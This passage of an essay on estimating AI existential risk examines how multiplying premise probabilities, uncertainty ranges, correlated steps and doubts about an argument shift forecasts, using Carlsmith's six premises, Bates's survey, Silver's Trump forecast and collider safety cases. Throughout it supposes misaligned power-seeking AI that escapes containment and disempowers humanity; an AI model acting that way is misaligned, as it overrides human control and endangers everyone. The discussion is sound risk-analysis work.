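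When the premises are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Each of the six premises here has a mean of 0.5, so the mean of the product is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. A forecaster who assigned exactly 0.5 to every premise would get the same figure. Using ranges instead leaves the mean unchanged but pulls the median far below it, because a value below 0.5 reduces the product by a larger factor than a value equally far above 0.5 increases it. Changing one premise from 0.5 to 0.1 divides the product by 5, while changing another from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies it by only 1.8.

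*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023) shows the same effect with the real premises. Its authors rebuilt the six-step argument in Analytica, a program for drawing and running models of this kind, and replaced each credence with a distribution. They used bell curves on the logarithm of the odds, which keeps every value between 0 and 1, and centred each curve on Carlsmith's number. As they widened all six curves together, the median probability of catastrophe fell from 5% to about 0.75%. The mean hardly moved. (It fell very slightly, because they had held the median of each input fixed and not its mean.)

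It would be strange if the world became safer because a forecaster became less sure. The effect also reverses if the argument is structured differently. Suppose that humanity survives only if it solves six separate problems, and that the right credence for solving each one is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. The median probability of survival is then 0.07%, so widening the ranges now seems to make catastrophe more likely. Widening the ranges does not change the mean in either case.

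### Should a bet follow the mean or the median?

If the payout could be collected, a ticket that pays $100 if the catastrophe in the six-premise example happens would have a fair price of $1.56, because the mean probability is about 1.6%. If 6,400 separate worlds each faced this risk, about 100 of them would suffer the catastrophe, but a forecast based on the median would predict only about five. Anyone who used the median to price the ticket would sell it for 7 cents and lose money on average.

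The asteroid shows why this is so even when the forecaster expects the estimate to fall. Once the asteroid had become too faint to observe, astronomers could foresee that the next observations would most likely cut the chance of it hitting the Moon from about 4% to nearly zero. The median of their possible future estimates was therefore close to zero, but acting on that median would have meant ignoring the less likely case in which the observations confirmed a hit.

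Much the same applies to policy. If a safety measure would remove the danger completely, the expected harm it prevents is the mean probability multiplied by the size of the harm. In the example, a government that used the median instead would undervalue the measure by a factor of more than twenty. The rest of the distribution matters when the government can learn more before it commits. Most of the danger in the example comes from the top two rows, which together have an 11% chance. Cheap research that could identify those cases would be valuable, because the government could then save its most expensive precautions for them.

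### Does uncertainty dissolve the risk?

Alex Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (2022) argues that people who multiply single estimates of each step's probability have overestimated the danger. Bates wrote it for a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker that put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 15% if AGI is invented. A search of two online forums had turned up eleven models with explicit steps and probabilities. All were either Carlsmith's model or reviews that put new numbers into it.

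Bates therefore surveyed 42 readers of forums and blogs where people discuss AI risk. The survey modified the six steps to assume that AGI would be invented and to set no end date. The average answers ranged from 57%, for AI growing powerful enough to disempower humanity, to 97%, for strong incentives to build it. The six averages multiplied to 18.7%, while respondents' direct estimates of the whole risk averaged 23.2%.

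The next stage was a simulation that mixed the respondents' answers. It took one person's answer for the first step, another's for the second and so on, multiplied the six, and repeated this 5,000 times. In just over half of the runs, the probability of catastrophe came out below 3%. As a single best estimate Bates reported 1.6%. (It is a coincidence that the mean in the six-premise example is also 1.6%.)

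This 1.6% is neither a mean nor a median. It is the geometric mean of the odds: convert each of the 5,000 probabilities to odds, multiply them all together, take the 5,000th root, and convert the result back into a probability. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.65%. Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6%, measured as a ratio, therefore came from the choice of summary. Mixing answers from different people had an effect of its own, as the results without mixing show:

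| How the survey answers were multiplied | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers mixed between respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

The mean is higher in the first row because respondents who worried about one step tended to worry about others, and mixing their answers removes that correlation.

Bates borrowed the method from a 2018 paper on the Fermi paradox by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord. The paradox is that we see no sign of aliens, even though simple calculations suggest that there should be many civilisations. Those calculations also multiply several very uncertain factors. Suppose that a coin toss decided whether the galaxy contained a million civilisations besides our own or none. The average would be half a million, but we would have an even chance of being alone, so an empty sky would be no surprise.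 For the Fermi paradox, then, the ranges do change the answer.

Wider ranges do not change the probability in the same way for AI, because the question is different. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* explains that the Fermi question is how likely it is that the number of civilisations is below one. Wider ranges raise that probability by putting more of the distribution at the low end. The AI question is about the probability of a single event, and when a forecaster is unsure of that probability, the answer is the mean of the possible values.

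Readers of the essay raised the same objection with simpler examples. Suppose you win a game if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair. The second is a trick coin that lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, and you think the two possibilities are equally likely. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, which averages to 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. If someone offers to pay you $80 if you win and charge you $20 if you lose, you should accept because you gain $5 on average, but you would refuse if you used the 9% estimate.

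In about 5% of the simulations, the probability of catastrophe was 50% or more. Those runs alone contribute at least 0.05 × 50% = 2.5% to the overall probability, so the total would be above 1.6% even if every other run had zero risk.

The geometric mean of odds is easier to defend for combining forecasts from different people. Its defenders point to large comparisons in which it beat the ordinary mean. It is also sensitive to the difference between 1% and 0.01%, which barely affects an ordinary mean. But this defence applies to people who have each thought about the whole question, and most of the 5,000 mixed sets of answers matched no single respondent's views. A few extreme respondents can also change the result substantially. When Bates dropped the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each step, in reply to a reader's suggestion, the geometric mean of the odds rose from 1.6% to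 about 7%.

The 1.6% is therefore not a good basis for a bet. If we accept the survey and the mixing, the figure to use is 9.65%, which is lower than the Future Fund's 15%, but not dramatically. Bates's other conclusion, that the risk is more likely than not below 3%, doesn't conflict with this, because it concerns the estimate a forecaster would probably reach after learning the right credence for every step.

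Bates put more weight on that conclusion than on the headline figure, and argued that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the world is a high-risk or a low-risk one. In the simulations, the step that best separated the two was whether people could contain an AI that had begun to seize power. This is close to premise 5, on which the superforecasters and Carlsmith had differed by a factor of eight. It looks like a good target for research, though the survey measured how much 42 people disagreed, not how much of that disagreement research would remove. Some of the disagreement may also reflect choices that nobody has made yet. If containment depends on what governments and companies decide, a funder might do more good by influencing those decisions than by trying to predict them.

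## Does multiplying many steps make the estimate too low?

When superforecasters judged Carlsmith's six premises one at a time, their median probabilities multiplied to 0.2%, but their median estimate of the overall risk was 1%. Some critics think estimates built from many steps usually come out too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, called this the "multiple stage fallacy" in 2016. His main example was a forecast about an American election.

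### Six stages for Donald Trump

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. He divided the contest into six stages: the early free-for-all, closer scrutiny, the votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, the thinning of the field, the accumulation of delegates and the endgame at the convention. *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (HotAir, 2015) quotes his explanation that giving Trump a 50% chance of surviving each stage produces the 2% figure. The product is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%.

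By late March 2016 Trump had passed the first four of Silver's six stages. Silver's numbers implied a 0.5² = 25% chance of passing the last two, while bettors on prediction markets put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at 74%. According to Political Wire's *Trump has to win on first ballot* (2016), Trump's chance on the betting exchange Betfair fell from about 70% in late March to 56% on 1 April. Even 56% was more than double the 25% implied by Silver's numbers, and Trump won the nomination.

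One surprise can't prove a 2% forecast wrong, but Silver concluded that his was too low. In May 2016 he admitted that his early forecasts were overconfident and based on educated guesses rather than a statistical model, according to Business Insider's *Nate Silver: Why I 'screwed up' on Donald Trump*. *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016) quotes his view that 10% or 15% would have been reasonable. Giving Trump a 70% chance at each stage instead of 50% would have produced 12%.

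Part of the gap between 25% and 74% comes from extra information. The 25% estimate is based only on Trump having passed four stages, while bettors in March also knew how large his victories were and which rivals remained. Still, the gap is wide enough to make the method suspect. Yudkowsky attributes this kind of error to three habits: forecasters don't revise their view of later steps given that the earlier ones happened, they avoid high probabilities, and they leave out other routes to the same outcome.

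### Later steps depend on earlier ones

The multiplication rule requires each step's probability to assume that the earlier steps have happened. Yudkowsky suspects that when Silver estimated the delegate stage, he pictured Trump as he seemed in August 2015. He should have pictured a Trump who had already won a string of primaries. A candidate with a 50% chance at each stage has only a 6% chance of passing four in a row, so passing all four is good evidence that 50% was too low.

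Suppose Silver had thought it 90% likely that Trump was an ordinary candidate, with a 50% chance at each stage, and 10% likely that he was an exceptional campaigner, with a 90% chance at each. Trump's average chance at a single stage is then 54%, and multiplying six of these gives 2.5%. The correct answer treats the two cases separately:

0.9 × 0.5⁶ + 0.1 × 0.9⁶ = 1.4% + 5.3% = 6.7%

Four victories are about 10.5 times as likely for the exceptional campaigner (0.9⁴ ÷ 0.5⁴). By Bayes' rule, they raise the odds that Trump is one from 1:9 to 10.5:9, or 54%. His chance of passing the last two stages is then 55% rather than 25%.

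The effect can be much larger. In the previous section's example of six independent premises, each equally likely to deserve 0.1 or 0.9, the mean of the product was 1.6%. Suppose instead that the premises share a cause, so that either all six deserve 0.9 or all six deserve 0.1. The mean is now:

0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

This is 17 times as high, although the average credence for each premise on its own is still 0.5. The difference appears when we write out the credences that the multiplication rule actually asks for:

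| Premise | Credence on its own | Credence if all the earlier premises are true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% |
| 4 | 50% | 90% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 6 | 50% | 90% |
| Product | 1.6% | 27% |

Once the first premise or two have come true, the forecaster should be nearly certain that 0.9 is the right probability for each of the six. Forecasters who know the rule can still get this wrong because, as Yudkowsky points out, people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising event than when they see it happen.

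### Reluctance to give high probabilities

A forecaster who gave the probabilities in the right-hand column might worry about looking overconfident, because several in a row are 90% and the future is uncertain. Yudkowsky thinks people tend to choose probabilities closer to 50%. The 74% market price in March 2016 implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win the convention. Without the market, few commentators would have dared to give probabilities that high.

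If a forecaster never assigns more than 80% to any step, they can assign at most 0.8⁶, or about 26%, to a catastrophe that requires six steps, however strong the evidence. If the same forecaster instead breaks survival into six required steps, they can assign at most 26% to survival, which puts catastrophe at 74% or more.

Adding steps makes the problem worse. In *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, one character imagines a claim that deserves a probability of 90% and an opponent who splits it into 24 smaller claims. If each one gets 95%, their product is only 29%. For the product to be 90%, each would need about 99.6%, a probability hardly anyone would feel comfortable giving.

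In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied ten factors to estimate the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less by 2043. Their credences ranged from 16% to 95%, and the product was 0.4%. They admit that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argue that theirs is fair because they took care over what each probability was conditional on. For example, they judged war and regulation more likely if AGI is on its way, because governments would react to it.

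Five of Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's ten factors are the probabilities that regulation, delays caused by AI itself, wars, pandemics and economic depressions don't derail progress. Setting all five to 100% raises the answer only to 1.1%, even though they look like the extra steps a sceptic might add to lower the total. Most of the reduction comes from three other factors: 16% for running an AGI for less than $25 an hour, 40% for finding a way for it to learn faster than people do, and 46% for making enough chips and power.

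An AGI's cost and the number of chips it requires both depend on how much computing it needs. If it needs little enough to be cheap, factories are also more likely to make enough chips. Asking whether the 46% allows for this is a better way to challenge 0.4% as too low than objecting to the number of steps.

### Other routes to the same outcome

Multiplying the steps of one route gives the probability of that route. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the point by dividing the total existential risk into outcomes that involve a specified AI catastrophe and outcomes that don't, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human power. The same division works for any chain of steps:

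P(outcome) = P(outcome and all the steps happen) + P(outcome and at least one step doesn't)

For example, if catastrophe followed in 10% of the cases where Carlsmith's systems are feasible but the incentives to build them are weak, that would add 0.65 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 1.3 percentage points to his estimate. This is about as much as he allowed for all scenarios outside the six premises combined.

Yudkowsky doesn't think missing routes did much harm to Silver's forecast, but he accused Jeff Kaufman of leaving routes out of an estimate of the chance that cryonics will work, meaning that people frozen after death can one day be revived. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that he saw one main route to revival and that the proposed alternatives were far less likely. He admitted a different counting mistake, which was that his first version had so many catch-all categories for things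 that might go wrong that together they gave cryonics a 75% chance of failing for "other reasons".

### Soares's review and Carlsmith's replies

Carlsmith knew of Yudkowsky's criticism and discussed it in the 2021 report. To check whether the number of premises was affecting the answer, he also wrote a version with only three:

1. People can affordably build the AI systems in question (65%).
2. Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy (35%).
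3. Misaligned systems disempower humanity, and this is an existential catastrophe (20%).

The product is again about 5%. This is only a weak check, because Carlsmith was used to thinking in terms of the six premises and was trying to keep his numbers consistent.

Nate Soares gave the same three premises 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he expects powerful AI sooner. He also thinks alignment is hard enough to be a problem if it can't be finished in the time between one team building a dangerous system and somebody deploying one. He doubts the world will get a useful warning, because few AI systems could do $1 trillion of damage without also being able to kill everyone.

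Soares also objects to the form of the argument. He says that people who want to look reasonably uncertain drift towards 50% for each step, which gives about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two. Soares suspected he was prone to the same bias, so he quickly put numbers on all six premises and got 69% instead of 77%. The drop fits his prediction, but it is only slight evidence of the bias because he had rounded his guesses to the nearest 5%.

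Most of the disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares comes from what they believe about AI and about how people will respond, and little of it comes from the number of premises. Using three premises instead of six left Carlsmith's estimate at about 5% and moved Soares's by eight percentage points, while the gap between them was about 70 points.

Carlsmith had also restated the argument as an estimate of the probability that humanity avoids this catastrophe, and got 95%. Soares replied that this doesn't fix the problem, because in both versions catastrophe is conjunctive (it needs every premise to be true) and survival is disjunctive (it needs only one premise to be false). He wanted to see survival treated as conjunctive too. For example, he supposed that survival requires all three of the following: at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and researchers who approach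 alignment seriously and competently. A forecaster who gives these 50%, 75% and 60% gets a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that survival needs all three conditions. People might still survive if AI arrived within 20 years, for example, or if a mediocre research community faced an easy problem. Suppose survival is certain if all three conditions hold and 20% likely if any is missing. The overall probability of survival is then 22.5% + 0.775 × 20% = 38%.

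He also argued that some claims do require several things to all happen. For example, multiplying probabilities is the right way to estimate the chance that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. The number of steps an argument needs depends on its subject, and shortening the argument can hide steps that still have to happen. Even the simplest case for catastrophe by 2070 requires powerful AI to arrive, alignment to be a real problem, and people to fail to solve it. Someone can be unsure about each of these for different reasons.

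Carlsmith doesn't think scenarios outside his premises make up close to half of the total risk. He thinks almost any story in which AI takes over involves enormous damage and a loss of human control, and that the main ones also involve strong incentives to build such AI and difficulty aligning it. If he is right, including the missing scenarios would less than double his estimate.

He conceded more about correlation. He was considering a higher credence for premise 5, because AI is more likely to be able to take over completely in a world where it has already done $1 trillion of damage. Very fast progress in AI or general incompetence could also make several premises true together. But he saw no obvious reason why the technical difficulty of alignment should depend on when powerful AI arrives or how well governments respond to it. The premises are therefore probably correlated, but less closely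 than in the 27% example.

### The same mistake on the other side

The multiple stage fallacy can make catastrophe look too likely as well as too unlikely, though people usually raise it against low estimates. Max Harms does so in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and estimated the risk in steps.

In the LessWrong dialogue, a pessimist called Doomimir argues that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems go from weaker than humans to stronger. Developers would need to handle every change correctly on the first attempt, which he thinks is beyond human ability. Simplicia, the other character, asks whether this is the multiple stage fallacy again. She points out that someone could have used the same reasoning to argue that image generators were impossible, because they have to get hands, birds, colours and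 composition right. Image generators exist because those problems aren't independent.

We can put numbers on her point. Suppose it is equally likely that the developers' methods carry over well to stronger systems, with a 99.9% chance of handling each change, or badly, with a 90% chance. The average is just under 95%, and multiplying 24 of these gives a 29% chance of handling everything. Treating the two cases separately gives:

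0.5 × 0.999²⁴ + 0.5 × 0.9²⁴ ≈ 53%

In both this example and the six-premise one, the shared cause raises the probability of the outcome that requires every condition to hold. That outcome is survival here and catastrophe in the six-premise example.

A forecaster can also go wrong by listing many separate routes to catastrophe. Suppose there are six, and the forecaster is reluctant to give any of them less than 20%. Adding them up gives an impossible 120%. As with the 18 risks in the survey by Saeri and colleagues, the probability that at least one occurs depends on how correlated they are. At 20% each, it is 74% if the routes are independent, but only 20% if they always occur together. Someone who says only that things could go wrong in many ways may be making this mistake without writing down any numbers.

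According to one reply to the dialogue, past problems can change a forecast in either direction. Developers are less likely to prevent the next problem if they noticed each earlier one only after it appeared, but there is more reason to hope they will prevent it if they prevented every earlier one.

### Is it really a fallacy?

The same reply includes a joke about a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistaken belief that the multiplication rule itself is false. The rule is a theorem, so any error must come from the credences or from the choice of steps.

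Kaufman thinks that estimating in steps is generally a good method. He says that his cryonics credences were conditional and that Yudkowsky may have missed the footnote explaining this, though Kaufman agrees that it is hard to imagine the earlier steps vividly enough. As an example of success, he cites the conversion funnel, in which a company estimates what share of people get through each step on the way to a purchase and multiplies the shares. He says this works much better than guessing the final figure. But companies can measure these shares on real customers, and nobody can do that for AI catastrophe. His stronger argument is that two examples of failure, both chosen by a critic, can't show how well the method works in general.

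Silver himself used steps to find a mistake in the betting on Trump that the overall odds didn't reveal. On 1 April 2016, bettors gave Trump a 56% chance of the nomination and gave a 63% chance that the convention would need more than one ballot. That left a 37% chance of a decision on the first ballot. Even if Trump won in all of those cases, the other 19 percentage points had to come from later ballots, so he needed at least a 19 ÷ 63 = 30% chance of winning if the first ballot didn't decide it. Silver thought this was much too high.

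### What a sound decomposition has to do

The safest way to deal with a shared cause is to make it the first step. Suppose that Carlsmith's premises 3, 4 and 5 all depend on how competently companies and governments handle dangerous technology, and that competence and incompetence are equally likely. A forecaster might give the three premises 20%, 40% and 15% in the competent world and 60%, 90% and 65% in the incompetent one. The averages are 40%, 65% and 40%, exactly the numbers in Carlsmith's report. But the three premises are all true with a probability of 1.2% in the first world and 35.1% in the second, which averages to 18.2%, compared with 10.4% from multiplying the averages. With his other three credences unchanged, the total rises from 5.1% to 9.0%. (This correction is needed only if the original credences did not already allow for the shared cause.)

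The forecaster then needs to include the routes to catastrophe that skip a step, and to make a separate estimate of survival based on what survival requires. The probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. Someone who gets 5% for catastrophe from one list of steps and 22.5% for survival from another has 72.5 percentage points unaccounted for, and must have left out ways of reaching one outcome or both.

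Forecasters can also check the calculated probability by estimating the whole probability directly and comparing the two. *Latent Coherence* (2026) made this comparison for AI language models. Within every model, answers had two to five times as much error when the two estimates were far apart as when they agreed. The direct estimate was more accurate in some models and the calculated one in others. People may differ from language models, but when a forecaster's two estimates disagree, at least one is wrong, and it could be the calculated one.

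## What if the argument behind the estimate is wrong?

A forecaster's argument can be bad even if they multiply the probabilities correctly and allow for shared causes. Its concepts may not fit the AI systems people end up building, or its steps may leave out what matters most. Many forecasters therefore adjust the estimate they get from their argument, but they disagree about whether to raise or lower it.

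### Doubts about a one-in-a-billion risk

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a safety report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the argument is sound. The probability the reader needs is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

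P(A) is the probability the reader gives to the argument being sound. P(X | not A) is the fallback probability, the probability the reader would give to the catastrophe if the argument turned out to be unsound. Suppose the reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and would give the catastrophe a one-in-a-thousand chance if it were. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the total probability of catastrophe is about a thousand times the report's figure.

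One in a thousand is probably too small an allowance for error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if all journals faced the scrutiny that leading ones do, and a paper can be seriously wrong without being retracted. Careful people make mistakes even when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test left an important reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

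The paper's main example is a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which some people feared might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout the universe without destroying the stars we can see, and calculated a risk below two in a billion per year. Their argument had about 30 steps, so if each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%. Even if the probability of disaster given an error were only one in a million, this would add three in a billion to the risk, which is more than the physicists' estimate.

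The argument did have a flaw, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out after the collider had been running for five years. If such collisions had destroyed most planets, only people on the surviving planets could examine the evidence, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the calculation and put the risk below one in a trillion per year. An unsound argument can still have a true conclusion, so the fallback probability need not be high.

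For the larger collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable risk. If society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of destroying the Earth would have to be below about 1.5 in ten million. If the safety argument had a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of disaster given a flawed argument would have to be below 0.15%. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it.

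Independent arguments for the same conclusion can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. CERN's defenders argued that any black holes the collider made would quickly decay. They also argued that if black holes didn't decay, they would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth, or such black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The collider could be dangerous only if both arguments were wrong.

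Doubt about the argument raises these estimates because they are so close to zero that almost any fallback probability is higher, and it lowers estimates close to 100%. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) distinguishes the confidence a model gives from the confidence someone should have after allowing for mistakes in the model. Its example is an election model that gives the incumbent a better than 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. If there is a 1% chance that the model is broken, and the incumbent would then have a 50% chance, the incumbent's overall chance is only 99.5%.

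### Which way does doubt move an estimate of AI risk?

Most estimates of AI risk are far enough from 0% and 100% that the fallback probability could be higher or lower than the estimate. For Carlsmith's original 5%, "sound" has to mean that his six premises and the credences he gave them are a reasonable guide to the risk. It cannot mean that all six premises are true, because the 5% already allows for any of them being false.

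Suppose a forecaster has 80% trust in the argument. If their fallback probability is 50%, the total is:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 50% = 14%

If it is 0.1%, the total is:

0.80 × 5% + 0.20 × 0.1% ≈ 4%

If it is 5%, the estimate stays the same. Doubting the argument can raise or lower the estimate, depending on what the forecaster would believe without it. The table applies the same 80% trust to three estimates from earlier: the product of the superforecasters' medians, Carlsmith's 5% and Soares's 77%.

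| Estimate from the argument | Fallback 0.1% | Fallback 5% | Fallback 50% | Fallback 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.18% | 1.2% | 10% | 18% |
| 5% | 4% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 77% | 62% | 63% | 72% | 80% |

The fallback probability matters most for the lowest estimate, which changes a hundredfold across the row. A sceptic who gets 0.2% from a chain of steps and stops there implicitly assumes either that the chain is almost certainly sound or that the fallback probability is very low.

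A fallback probability is hard to choose when little is known, but asking how the argument might fail can help. Someone might think that if the argument is flawed, it is equally likely that AI is an ordinary technology, with a 0.1% risk of catastrophe, or that the argument has missed the main dangers and the risk is 30%. Their fallback probability is then about 15%, which raises Carlsmith's estimate from 5% to 7%.

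### Default-failure and default-success

In the adversarial collaboration, the sceptics tended to think that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, while some of the concerned participants thought that many things must go right for it to survive. Langosco (2023) argues in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* that this difference determines how uncertainty should affect a forecast.

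Modern aviation is a default-success situation: it goes well unless much goes wrong. A crash usually takes several independent failures, such as bad weather, a misheard message and a pilot who skips part of a checklist. Writing an unfamiliar kind of computer program is a default-failure situation, where many things have to go right for it to work. The program usually crashes the first time, and fixing one bug leaves another that would also have crashed it. Langosco expects default failure when people try something for the first time or when a competent adversary is working against them, and thinks building AGI involves both.

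Langosco says it is a bad sign if AI researchers don't know what the systems they are building will do. He compares this to a company whose head of software security believes its system is almost certainly insecure. If a colleague points out that the security chief doesn't fully understand the system and might be wrong, that is hardly reassuring, because a system that its own security staff don't understand is unlikely to be safe.

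People often tell pessimists that the future is too uncertain for a forecast of 90%. Langosco replies that this objection doesn't explain why uncertainty should limit a forecast to 80% rather than 0.1%, and that 90% isn't much harder to reach than 10% for someone who started near zero. The arithmetic of odds supports the second point. Moving from 0.1% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111, while moving from 10% to 90% takes a ratio of 81. Measured in log odds, a forecaster at 10% already has more than half of the evidence needed to get from 0.1% to 90%, though they still need a lot more.

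Langosco also points to people who predicted in February 2020, with about 90% confidence, that Covid would be a disaster. They got many details wrong but were right overall. The example shows that confident predictions of disaster can be reasonable, though it is a single case chosen after the outcome was known.

### From 99% to 90%

Langosco does accept that a forecaster whose model gives 99% should usually lower it, and sketches how a pessimist might do so. Almost every scenario the pessimist can imagine ends in extinction, so the probability within the model is 99%. The model is almost certainly wrong somewhere, but most errors would make things worse. There are also many ways for events to turn out better than expected. Each is unlikely, but together they have a probability of about 10%, so the overall estimate falls to 90%. (Langosco describes the numbers as illustrative, though similar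 to some of his own reasoning.)

The formula shows what this requires. With 80% trust in the model, the fallback probability f has to satisfy:

0.80 × 99% + 0.20 × f = 90%

This gives f = 54%, so the pessimist would still consider catastrophe slightly more likely than not if the model turned out to be unsound. With 50% trust in the model, f would be 81%, and with 10% trust, 89%. Someone who says the model is "almost certainly wrong" but still estimates a 90% chance of catastrophe must therefore have a fallback probability close to 90%.

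Such a high figure is reasonable only if most surprises would be bad. The table lists the main possible surprises. Most come from Langosco's essay, but a reader suggested easy alignment in the comments on *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well*. The point about partial solutions comes from *P(doom\|AGI) is high*.

| Surprise | Effect on the danger | Why |
|---|---|---|
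| Very capable AI turns out to be easy to align | Lower | Developers get safe systems without needing a breakthrough |
| Researchers learn to read the inner workings of AI systems sooner than expected | Lower | They could show clearly when a system has the wrong goals |
| Governments restrict the training of the largest models | Lower | Safety researchers might gain about ten years |
| Progress slows once AI is close to human level | Lower | People have longer to study dangerous systems before stronger ones arrive |
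| The first AI to outdo human scientists has abilities nobody expected | Higher | Safety plans designed for a different kind of system would probably fail |
| A promising safety method solves only part of the alignment problem | Higher | The unsolved parts could still cause a catastrophe |
| Governments and the public react unpredictably | Probably higher | It becomes harder to plan a useful response |

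Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates* and puts the risk of AI catastrophe at roughly 50%, admits in *Jim Babcock's Mainline Doom Scenario* that he would have wrongly expected humanity to lose control once AI was useful, highly general and able to pass the Turing test. People have lived with such systems for several years. This counts against models in which the danger arrives with the first general AI, but much less against models in which it arrives with systems far more capable than people.

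### Does default failure need its own argument?

A reader of *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AI will go well* objected that nobody can know that AI is a situation where failure is the default without a model of AI, and that sceptics dispute that model. Langosco agreed that the claim needs a model, and said the essay wasn't meant to persuade a sceptic that the risk is high.

The objection limits what the security analogy can show. A security chief has good reason to distrust an unfamiliar system even if one analysis of it is wrong, because everyone in the profession has seen many insecure systems. But the belief that AI goes badly by default comes mostly from the same arguments about alignment and power-seeking that the pessimist used to reach 99%. If those arguments are unsound, the pessimist can't reuse them to justify a fallback probability of 54% or more. A high fallback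 is justified if the pessimist is wrong only about smaller things, such as which company builds AGI or what it looks like, because the reasons for expecting failure would still hold.

Another reader, who writes as titotal, argued that the pessimist needs to be sure of four things: that people build the AI, that it rebels, that it defeats humanity, and that it then kills or enslaves everyone. Catastrophe requires all four, so a forecaster who puts it at 90% must give each step an average of about 97%, given the steps before it. Langosco accepted the arithmetic and said the first step, building such AI within about 30 years, seemed the most uncertain. Titotal thought that step was the most likely and that defeating humanity was "vastly unlikely". By then they were discussing which claims about AI were doubtful, which is what Langosco had wanted sceptics to do instead of appealing to uncertainty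 in general.

### The case for discounting long arguments

In *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere distrusts long chains of reasoning that use imperfect concepts. Many early arguments about AI risk were about an idealised agent that calculates the best action for its goal, or a much stronger version of the 1980s program Eurisko. Today's systems learn from large amounts of data and work quite differently. Some of the old concerns may still apply to them, but Sempere isn't sure which, and so lowers the probability.

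Sempere compares this with the case for taxing the value of land. In theory the tax doesn't distort anyone's decisions, because owners can't change the amount of land. But a government first has to measure what the land is worth without its buildings, and the measurement may bring back the inefficiency that the theory rules out. Each step of the argument can look valid even though "land value" means something slightly different in theory and in practice. The meanings of "intelligence" and "goal" could shift in the same way in arguments about AI. Sempere accepts, for example, that an arbitrarily powerful AI would be very dangerous, but doubts that we can infer much from this about the systems of the next few decades.

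To account for the chance that their argument is wrong, Sempere suggests that forecasters ask whether their model is roughly correct and how likely catastrophe is if it isn't (the fallback probability). He is also cautious because some arguments are more likely to be heard than others, and he considers a 70% or 80% probability of catastrophe within our lifetimes "probably just incorrect". His own estimate is around 10%.

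Distrust of the concepts is unlikely to explain the whole gap between 80% and 10%. Even with a fallback probability of zero, a forecaster whose argument gives 80% would end at 10% only if they put no more than 12.5% trust in the argument. Sempere also disagrees with the pessimists about the individual steps of the argument. He gave only about a 40% chance that people will be able to build advanced power-seeking AI at reasonable cost by 2070, and progress since then has made that figure look too low. If nearly all of his 10% depends on such systems, his estimates imply about a 25% chance of catastrophe once they are feasible, and a forecaster who is now sure they will become feasible should move towards 25%.

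Holden Karnofsky suggested a stronger kind of discount in a post for the charity evaluator GiveWell (2014). In what he calls cluster thinking, people limit the weight of any very uncertain argument, however extreme its conclusion. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty then gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times as promising.

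Probabilities have a similar limit because they can't exceed 100%. An argument with a 10% chance of being sound can raise a forecast by at most 10 percentage points, but that can still be a large change. If the probability of catastrophe is 99% when the argument is sound and 0.1% otherwise, the total is about 10%, even though the forecaster thinks the argument is probably unsound. A sceptic can keep the total below 1% only by giving the argument less than a 1% chance of being sound.

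### Liam Robins's discounts

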